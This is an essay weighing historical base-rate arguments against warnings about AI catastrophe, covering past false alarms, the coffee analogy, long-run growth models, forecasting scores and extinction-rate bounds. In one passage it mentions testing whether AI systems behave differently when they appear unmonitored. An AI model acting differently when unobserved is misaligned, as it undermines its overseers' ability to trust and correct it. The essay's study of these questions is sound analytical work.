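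Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes the best recent case for scepticism in his 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He finds that during the Industrial Revolution almost no ordinary people expected technology to destroy civilisation. That fear took hold just after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, which by Landau-Taylor's reckoning is roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War, when soldiers had pikes and muskets. After 1945 people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and later that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter". His list also includes predictions of mass starvation, exhausted mines, a world too polluted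 or too hot to live in and, most recently, disaster from AI.

Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow the same pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions. Some of them then argue vividly in public that it could happen within a decade or two. This requires looser assumptions, which they state carefully but journalists, activists and novelists leave out. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He says the mistake is always the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon", and he believes that those who warn about AI are making it again.

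This explains well how a false warning spreads, but a true one might spread the same way. Landau-Taylor accepts that the pattern is separate from whether any given prediction is plausible, and he tells readers to judge each on its technical merits. He also counts some untested predictions as failures. The forecasts of global fallout and nuclear winter described what would follow a large nuclear war, which has not happened. He thinks the nuclear winter models have held up badly, but some climate scientists still publish models in which billions of people starve.

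### Coffee

The best-known version of the argument compares AI to coffee. It goes back to a Twitter thread by Daniel Jeffries, who writes about AI. More than 800,000 people saw the thread, and the newsletter *AI #45* reproduces much of it. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, has made the same comparison, according to the blogger algon33 in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025).

Jeffries recounts how rulers attacked coffee for hundreds of years. European monarchs saw coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, so they closed them and taxed or arrested the owners. In parts of the Islamic world, powerful men treated coffee as an intoxicant and issued fatwas against it. People eventually accepted coffee and forgot that anyone had opposed it. Jeffries expects the same of AI, and thinks that in ten years, children who grow up with it will wonder what the fuss was about.

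He predicts that people will accept AI, but people have accepted dangerous things before. Smokers were comfortable with cigarettes for decades. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that one could write the same mocking thread about people who worried about crack in the 1980s, or about the mass marketing of the painkiller oxycodone. Another reader pointed out that the monarchs had reason to worry. Charles II of England tried to ban coffee houses in 1675 because his opponents met in them, and in 1688 a group of lords invited a Dutch army to England, and Charles's brother lost the throne as a result.

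Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote the fullest reply. He first points out that people have also worried about things that did happen, so somebody has to explain why AI is more like coffee than like those. He then considers two better arguments that Jeffries might have meant. One is that most technologies turn out fine, but Alexander notes that people who argue this way also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The other is that the world never ends, but those two warnings were about many deaths, not everyone's, and mass death has come several times, with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Nobody thought coffee would end the world either. Alexander concludes that the coffee example shows only that somebody once worried about something and was wrong. He compares using it to dismiss worries about AI with arguing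 that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander then remembers liking the same kind of argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, publicly dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms in September 1933. Less than twenty-four hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses the story to caution people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible. Alexander had found it "cute and helpful", but he now admits that a hostile reader could summarise it as "one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too".

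Alexander tries three ways of rescuing both stories:

- *As proof that confident people can be wrong.* One example is enough to refute a person who is 100% certain, but hardly anyone is. You can name someone who won the lottery and still be very confident that you won't.
- *As a reminder of many similar cases.* Coffee is supposed to bring to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But listeners can also remember tobacco, leaded petrol and the years before the First World War, when people worried too little. To use the reminder properly, you would have to show that panics outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander puts this somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and adds that demanding it would rule out more than 90% of public discussion.
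- *As one piece of evidence among others.* If you learn by chance that Russia has good tanks, you should think it slightly likelier to win its war in Ukraine. If the person telling you went looking for facts in Russia's favour, you should hardly change your mind, since there was bound to be at least one. Everybody already knew that some past fear had been groundless.

Alexander is still puzzled about why anyone finds the coffee argument convincing. He is right that the two stories have the same form, and neither supplies a base rate. How much they can support depends on the conclusion. Citing Rutherford's mistake is a fair reply to someone who thinks the discussion should end when an eminent scientist calls something impossible. But his mistake isn't evidence that superintelligence is close, just as the history of coffee isn't evidence that AI is safe.

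### Three attempts to count

Some researchers have tried to do what Alexander thought might be impossible, at least for warnings about health and the environment. Their answers differ widely.

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, took 31 public controversies about technology from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. They dated from 1948 to 1971, so scientists had had a generation to find out who was right. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, he judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. One strength of the design is that Lawless chose the cases long before Mazur scored them. But Lawless was looking for controversies, so his list would omit warnings that everyone ignored.

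Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were more often right when newspapers were not already full of health scares, but the amount of hype made no difference.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tested the complaint that cautious regulators keep acting on imaginary dangers. They collected warnings that somebody had already called false, by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases, most of them from a few works. One of these works was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares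 of Recent Times*, by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against scientific reviews.

| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists are still unsure | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted on the warning | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
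| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The genuine false alarms were a maize disease in 1971, a flu outbreak in 1976, the supposed danger of eating irradiated food, and saccharin, which the US government made manufacturers label as a possible cause of cancer.

The count of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker evidence against the view that warnings usually fail than it appears, because it depends on a strict definition. A case counted only if a regulator had acted and scientists had later established with at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism therefore doesn't count, even though large studies found no link, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong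 would still count this harmful claim as a false alarm.

The verdict of "real" is also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner had published an earlier version of their analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of checking but objected that they had called highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox argued that they had counted one risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, and others because they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Their list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but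 stand by their conclusion that genuine false alarms are rare.

These numbers would not be a base rate for warnings even if every case had been sorted correctly, because the cases came from lists of suspected false alarms. They are better evidence about the people who compile such lists, who seem too quick to call warnings false.

The count most favourable to the sceptic comes from researchers who campaigned against climate policy. J. Scott Armstrong, a prominent scholar of forecasting, presented it to the US Congress in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011). The team asked experts for past alarms that resembled the one over global warming, and kept 26 of the 71 suggestions (Green, 2011, *The Global Warming Alarm*). To qualify, an alarm had to predict human catastrophe from people's effects on the environment, have the backing of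 experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. Armstrong and Green scored the cases themselves and decided that none of the 26 forecasts had been correct. They also judged that governments had intervened in 23 cases, never effectively and in 20 of them harmfully.

The 26 include lead in petrol, asbestos and second-hand tobacco smoke. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general method but looked up two cases he knew about. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (Gelman, 2013) reports that the team gave radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, a score of −1 for accuracy. That score means the forecast was wrong in direction, which would imply that breathing radon prevents lung cancer. Gelman's understanding was that experts agreed radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

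Both teams list acid rain, CFCs, radon, mercury in fish and second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner classify all five as real risks, while Armstrong and colleagues count them as failed forecasts. So the teams disagree about individual cases as well as about which cases to include. Of the three counts, Mazur's is the most likely to be a fair sample, and in it warnings were right slightly more often than wrong. But the sample is small and consists of health scares from half a century ago. Gelman's other complaint applies here too. A danger like radon can kill only a limited number of people, so it is a poor guide to a danger whose death toll might have no limit.

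algon33 takes on the cultural examples that none of these researchers counted, and claims that the people who gave the warnings were mostly right. Looms did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did help revolutionaries, and books did make people worse at reciting epic poems from memory. The blogger grants that the benefits were usually greater, and that the warners got many details wrong. Readers objected that anyone can pick examples, and answered with predictions that had failed, such as that of the Rapture, in which some Christians had expected to be taken up to heaven just the month before. These readers have a point, since showing that people do not exaggerate new threats would take a sample that nobody had chosen for the purpose. Jeffries would need one too.

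### When people listen

A predicted disaster can fail to happen because people acted on the warning, and CFCs are the best example. The UN Environment Programme has estimated that limiting them prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited in Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013). Someone who checks only whether the predicted disaster occurred will count the chemists who warned about CFCs as wrong, along with Miller.

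Alexander's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) looks at a group of such cases. He concludes that Americans worry less about air and water pollution than they used to because environmentalists solved much of the problem. Mercury levels in Great Lakes fish fell, for instance, and he knows of nobody who attributes that to anything but stricter laws. Landau-Taylor gives a similar account but credits industry, which developed the filters and treatment plants, though he mentions that most rich countries made companies install them.

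A warning like this should be judged as a claim about what will happen if nobody acts, which means looking at a place where nobody did. This is straightforward for the American flu scare of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner recount that swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world that winter. Most of the world had not been part of the programme, so the vaccine can't explain why the pandemic never came. The alarm was false, though it may still have been reasonable given what the doctors knew at the time.

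There was no such comparison for ozone, because every country shares the same atmosphere. The evidence that the warning was right comes from chemistry and from the hole that scientists had already measured over Antarctica.

It is unclear whether the year 2000 bug counts as a failed prediction of doom. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year, and programmers warned that they would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that countries which spent little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries had fewer old computers and ran American software that American engineers had already fixed. Both could be partly right. If AI goes well after years of safety research, people will probably have the same argument about whether the research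 was needed.

Someone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen should get credit for averting it only if they said beforehand what would prevent it and somebody then did it. The chemists meet this test because they said that industry should stop releasing CFCs, and governments made it stop. Ehrlich doesn't, because he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famine he predicted, though his defenders might say that high-yield crops averted it.

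### What a failed warning is worth

Even if most warnings turn out to be wrong, it doesn't follow that people should ignore them. Imagine 100 new technologies, of which 10 will do serious harm. People warn about 9 of the harmful ones and 45 of the 90 harmless ones.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Nobody warned | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

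Of the 54 warnings, 45 (83%) were wrong, but a warning is still evidence that a technology will do serious harm. Before you know whether anyone has warned about a technology, the chance that it will do serious harm is 10%. That chance rises to 9 in 54, or 17%, if somebody has warned about it, and falls to 1 in 46, or about 2%, if nobody has. A technology that somebody has warned about is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be harmful as one that nobody has.

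The warnings are informative because people warn about 90% of harmful technologies but only 50% of harmless ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.8, so a warning multiplies the odds of harm by 1.8, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 5. You can't work out this ratio from the failure rate. If 17 of the 100 technologies were harmful and people warned about all 100, 83% of warnings would still fail, but a warning wouldn't change the odds of harm.

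A researcher would need all four cells of the table to find out which world we live in. Mazur, Hansen and Tickner, and Armstrong's team all collected warnings, so at best they filled in the top row, which covers technologies that people warned about. Nobody seems to have made a comparable list of technologies that appeared without warning and sorted them into harmful and harmless.

If a harm has a 17% chance of happening and precautions would certainly prevent it, they are worth taking whenever the harm would cost more than six times as much as they do. The precautions will usually turn out to have been unnecessary, as fire insurance does for most households.

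### Prophets and specialists

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said he personally put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Fortune (2026) reports that two other safety researchers at Anthropic supported the account he endorsed. A sceptic may want to group his estimate with the failed predictions of Miller and Camping.

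Landau-Taylor finds that fears of technological apocalypse affect believers much as the old Christian movements did. He describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on AI risk, as offering a choice between extermination and a permanent utopia, which sounds like a Last Judgment. But he leaves the religious movements out of his reference class because their followers expected Christ to perfect society rather than a machine to destroy it.

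A better reason for keeping them apart is that the forecasts were made in different ways. Miller worked out his date from the Book of Daniel, so his failure is good evidence against that method but almost no evidence about people who study a technology for a living. Hubinger could be badly wrong, but other researchers can test parts of his reasoning by experiment. For instance, they can test whether today's AI systems behave differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring them.

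If the class is instead serious warnings that technology would end civilisation, it is very small. Landau-Taylor's main examples are bombing, fallout, nuclear winter, famine, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The warnings about fallout and nuclear winter are untested because they depend on a war that has not happened. Governments acted on pollution, and global warming is still going on. That leaves bombing, famine and exhausted resources as clear failures, which is fewer than the ten cases Flyvbjerg wanted as a minimum for forecasting the cost of a road. These three do show that intelligent and well-informed people can be confidently wrong about the end of civilisation. Ehrlich, who predicted famine, was a distinguished scientist, although he specialised in butterflies rather than agriculture.

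Hubinger's warning fits some of Mazur's clues to a valid warning but not others. He is a specialist, and his employer publishes a good deal of research. But he offered the 10% as a personal estimate, on social media, when the news was already full of alarm about AI. As in the invented example, it also matters how often the builders of harmless technologies have said that their work might kill everyone. That seems to be rare, though again nobody has made the list. If it is rare, such a warning should count for much more than a king's opinion of coffee.

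Finally, Hubinger gave a probability, and a person who says 10% expects the disaster not to happen. If experts issued ten independent warnings of this kind and each 10% was exactly right, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten disasters occurred (0.9^10). Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters of doom can never be publicly proved wrong, and he is right about any single forecast. A correct forecast of extinction could not be publicly confirmed either, because nobody would be left to confirm it. The best available test of these forecasters is how well they predict smaller things along the way, such as how fast AI improves.

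## "The world has always carried on"

Some people doubt dramatic forecasts about AI because almost every year has resembled the one before, and humans have lived through at least 200,000 years. They argue that change is usually slow, so a sudden transformation, whether wonderful or terrible, is unlikely. They also argue that humanity is hard to destroy, since it has survived so far. Both arguments use stretches of time, such as years or lifetimes, as the reference class, which gives far more cases than any list of inventions or warnings. But it is hard to decide which past years resemble the next few decades.

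### One lifetime in three thousand

The essayist Freddie deBoer makes the first claim in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* by calculating how much of human history one life covers. He takes modern humans to be about 250,000 years old and supposes that they will last another 50,000. Someone who lives to 100 is then alive for one three-thousandth of human history, or 0.03%. (deBoer writes 0.33%, which is a slip.) He asks why the most important period in that history should happen to overlap with such a short span, and he thinks people are prone to believe it does because each of us experiences the world from the centre. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth has a special place, and deBoer wants people who write about AI not to assume that their own time is special unless they have extraordinary evidence.

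He also argues that progress has slowed. Electricity, modern plumbing, germ theory, cars and flight all spread between about 1830 and 1970, and he considers them immensely more important than the iPhone. In a later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer recalls that brilliant people expected the Human Genome Project to change human life forever, and that its results were underwhelming. He writes that the best bet anyone can ever make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

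Scott Alexander answered deBoer in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He says the fraction is right for events like asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century. Other events depend on how many people are alive. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so that is roughly the chance that the greatest playwright in history is among them. A third kind, which includes nuclear weapons and global warming, depends on technology and wealth, so people in 184,500 BC could not have built a hydrogen bomb.

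Alexander checks deBoer's reasoning by asking when humanity came closest to destroying itself. He thinks it was probably in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. That was within deBoer's lifetime, but by deBoer's reasoning the chance of this was only about one in three thousand.

For the third kind of event, Alexander estimates how much of all technological and economic progress happened within a modern lifetime such as deBoer's. He prefers to measure progress on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally, because a farmer who goes from 10 bushels to 100 has made a bigger advance than one who goes from 10,000 to 10,100. On that scale the share is about 20%. In dollars it would be two thirds, since world output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born. A rough calculation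 from productivity data gives 15%, which Alexander adopts as the chance that the most exciting advance so far falls within deBoer's life. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles the figure to get about a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

Alexander has no comparable estimate for the end of the world. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect that in their lifetimes. This figure is a measure of how surprised to be if the world ends, not how likely that is, and Alexander says he does not know how to work out the likelihood from it.

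Alexander's readers argued about one possible method, the doomsday argument. It treats you as a random draw from all humans who will ever live, so you have an even chance of being in the second half. If you measure history in years, that gives humanity an even chance of lasting another 250,000. If you measure it in births, it gives an even chance that fewer people will be born from now on than the roughly 115 billion born so far. At today's 130 million births a year, another 115 billion would take under 900 years. One reader on Astral Codex Ten took this sort of conflict as a sign that the method is broken. Alexander still thought it gives sensible answers, and pointed out that the hour of his birth gives a decent estimate of the length of a day.

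Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that our era is very unlikely to be so influential, and Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition of an influential time is ambiguous. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, discusses an argument that makes a strong presumption against living in special times, like deBoer's, less comforting. Suppose the present looks like a turning point, but you refuse to believe that you are one of the most important people out of trillions. You can hold both views if humanity is about to die out, because then there will never be trillions of people. Mogensen finds ways to resist this conclusion.

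Alexander gives these numbers little weight. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that prior. deBoer also accepts that extraordinary evidence could outweigh a low prior. They disagree mainly about whether the evidence on AI is that strong, and a base rate calculated from human history can't settle that question.

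### The growth record

Economists have estimated total world output back to the Stone Age, and we can use these estimates to test whether change is usually slow. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) finds that three periods of steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, fit two million years of estimates well. The world economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last.

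The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years, so a growth mode a hundred times faster would double it in 55 days. To grow by a factor of a few hundred, the economy needs eight or nine doublings, which take 120 to 135 years at the industrial pace. Hanson thought the industrial mode had already lasted about a century, so if the pattern held, the next mode was nearly due. Hanson said only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from that June, Hanson (1998) gave a wider range for the doubling time, one month to four years, and thought the change might come within about 50 years.

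The range is wide because history contains only two such transitions. People who forecast railway costs would consider two cases an analogy rather than a base rate. Hanson's figures also imply that Alexander overestimated the share of growth that happened in deBoer's lifetime. Three modes with a few hundredfold growth in each add up to about fifteen triplings of output since the beginning, so the one tripling in deBoer's lifetime is about 7% of logarithmic growth, not 20%. Alexander's method would then give about a 13% chance of another revolution in a lifetime, still hundreds of times deBoer's fraction.

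The economist David Roodman fitted one continuous curve instead of separate modes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets bigger, because richer societies can support more people and more research, which produce better technology, which makes them richer. Each doubling then takes less time than the last. If the first took 1,000 years and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 5,000 years. Roodman's equation includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for this "explosion", with a median of 2047. Roodman (2026) has the same median.

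Output can't become infinite, and Roodman calls the result implausible. If the model includes natural resources that can run out, an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that the credible range of futures is wide. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the model's forecast as a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% now.

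In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. On their curve, the population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted well until the 1960s, but then people began having fewer children as they grew richer. When the forecast date passed recently, the population was a little over eight billion. A critic in a discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's essay about his work, says the same thing happened to a population model by the economist Michael Kremer, which fitted a million years of data and then stopped working. The critic thinks this normally happens to models of early growth.

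Roodman's model also fits recent decades less well, when growth has been steady. His essay was written for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk among other things. In it, he replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation such as the Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one will. Another weakness is that most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, where a well-calibrated model would have only a fifth of them. History may have been less erratic than the model allows, or the early figures may be too smooth, since economists have to reconstruct world output in 10,000 BC largely from guesses about population.

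Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* presents continuous acceleration and a series of separate growth modes as two readings of the same record. On either reading, growth over the last two centuries has been far faster than ever before. But growth in the leading economies has hardly sped up in the last 150 years, so another acceleration looks fairly normal in light of the long record and far-fetched in light of the recent one alone. Deciding which period is the better guide requires a view about why growth stopped accelerating.

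The usual explanation is that good ideas get harder to find, so a society needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. For most of history, more output meant more people, and therefore more ideas. That loop broke when richer parents chose smaller families. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* points out that AI could restore it. If machines can do nearly everything workers do, an economy can turn its output into more machines, which produce more output, without population growth.

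Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption greatly changes what these models predict. If doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually settles down, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates towards infinity. This is a fair objection to predictions of infinite growth, but a weaker one to predictions of a decade or two of very fast growth, which could still happen first if returns diminish slowly. So the growth record can't support a forecast for 2047, but it is evidence against the view that steady growth is a law of history. Whether the old feedback returns depends on what AI can do.

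### A rock that predicts nothing

Even if great changes are possible, predicting that nothing much will happen is usually right. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander describes a security guard at a pillow shop. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is now right 99.9% of the time but useless, because the owner could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander tells similar stories about a doctor who says that every pain will go away and a futurist who gets the best Brier score of anyone by calling every invention hype.

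This can happen with a perfectly sound scoring rule. Take an event that has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 0%, like the rock, and a better one says 1%. It is easiest to square only the gap for the event itself, which gives half the score used in the forecasting tournament. The expected scores, where lower is better, are

- always 0%: 0.01 × 1² + 0.99 × 0² = 0.0100
- always 1%: 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099.

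The expert's advantage is real but tiny. After 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events has happened, in which case the rock has the better score. Somebody who overestimates the danger and always says 10% has an expected score of 0.0180, which is much worse. The rule therefore makes it easy to catch people who exaggerate a rare risk and hard to catch people who ignore it, although ignoring it may do far more harm.

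Alexander's most elaborate story shows how this could corrupt a whole profession. A queen appoints scholars to watch a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of them study the lava, and now and then one raises a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes scholars who raise false alarms and promotes those who were right. After 500 years only the rock's followers are left, and then the volcano erupts. Such a long quiet period is plausible, since a volcano with that level of risk has a 61% chance of going 500 years without erupting.

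He also argues that agreement among experts may add no new evidence. Suppose history makes you 99.9% sure that some disaster won't happen, and several experts then tell you that they have looked into it and agree. If they were only applying the same rule of thumb, you should stay at 99.9%, because going up to 99.999% would count one piece of evidence several times.

The rock may still be right about AI. It is usually right, which is why people like it. Its record shows that big surprises are rare, so an expert who disagrees needs evidence that this case is different. But we can't tell from the record whether a forecaster has examined AI and found little to worry about or would have said the same about anything. deBoer's remark also depends on the word "tomorrow", because small daily chances add up over years. If every day had a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing a change that makes life unrecognisable,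 it would be sensible to bet against it each morning, but there would be a 31% chance of at least one such day in ten years.

We can learn more from bets at stated odds than from a record of being right. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet about world output. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if in some year before the end of 2044 output is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. He can still take the bet because, at these odds, he makes money on average if his chance of winning is above one in six. A fourfold rise would need growth of about 7% a year for 20 years, which is roughly double the recent rate but far below what Roodman's model implies.

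In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a shorter wager, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that the American economy would stay basically "normal" for three years. The terms listed in *zeshen's Shortform* define "normal" broadly. deBoer can win with unemployment as high as 18%, or with an economy 35% larger than at the start, which would take growth of more than 10% a year, several times the usual American rate. A win for deBoer would count against people who expect an upheaval by 2029, but hardly at all against someone who gave it a 5% chance or who expects it in the 2030s.

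### Surviving 200,000 years

The second claim, that humanity is hard to destroy, has a surprisingly exact form. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, ask how dangerous nature could be, given that it has not killed everyone yet. They exclude risks that people create. They then assume that the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, has been the same every year. If that risk is *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

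*e*^(−*μt*).

Modern humans have lasted at least 200,000 years. Setting this expression equal to 0.1 and solving for *μ* gives the annual risk at which they had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, which is 2.303 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. An annual risk of about 1 in 14,000 would have left a one in a million chance, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true risk is lower. Older fossils give tighter limits. The table also applies this method to two much shorter records, the 81 years that nuclear weapons have existed and the four years since the chatbot ChatGPT brought the current kind of AI to the public.

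| Record of survival | Years | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving | Annual risk that leaves a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human genus, *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| With nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% | 16% |
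| With ChatGPT | 4 | 44% | 97% |

By the 10% test, 81 years of surviving nuclear weapons rule out only an annual extinction risk above about 2.8%. At 2.8% a year, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century. Almost everyone believes the risk from nuclear weapons is lower than that, but they base this on what they know about bombs, climate and governments. The survival record is too short to show it, and four years with a new kind of AI provide almost no evidence about that AI's risk.

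The long record offers little comfort about AI because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress, their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They give a rough example of how far a new risk could exceed it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, and only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but the example shows that a person can accept the whole 200,000-year record and still worry about the present.

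The bound seems solid within its limits. Typical mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1 in 560,000 per year, well below the bound. Asteroids more than five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are a possible exception, as they may happen every 17,000 years. But the largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

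### The anthropic shadow

The obvious objection is that humans could not have observed a world that hadn't carried on, which is an observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented their existence. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one is left to observe.

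Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in the next million years. An eruption leaves survivors one time in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and 50 of those still have people afterwards. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes 550 with anyone to study their geology, and only 50 of them, or 9%, show signs of an eruption. The real chance was 50%, so a scientist who relied on the average record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the eruption, the bigger the error. For events that would certainly kill everybody, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history. They apply this to hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes where the evidence comes mostly from the Earth. Astronomers who count asteroids through a telescope can avoid much of the problem.

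Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this objection could distort their result. They assumed that humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as developing writing or science. In a very dangerous world, the few who reached that step would mostly have done so unusually quickly, before something killed them, and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety. In their simplest model, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers tend to appear. The correction becomes large only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop and practically never comes early. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

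Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. He agrees that survivors on a dangerous planet tend to have a misleadingly quiet record. But dangerous planets rarely have survivors, so he argues that our survival is itself evidence that our planet is safer, and that this cancels out the first effect.

A larger version of the volcano example shows how. Half of the planets below are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and half are safer, with a 1 in 11 chance. As before, one eruption in ten leaves survivors.

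| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 1,400 | 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption on record | 540 | 38,600 |

Suppose you live on one of these planets and your geologists find one eruption in 11 periods. Among inhabited planets, that record is about four times as common on the dangerous kind as on the safer kind (39% against 10%), which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But so few dangerous planets still have people that nearly 99% of the inhabited planets with your record are the safer kind, so the observed rate of 1 in 11 is a good guide.

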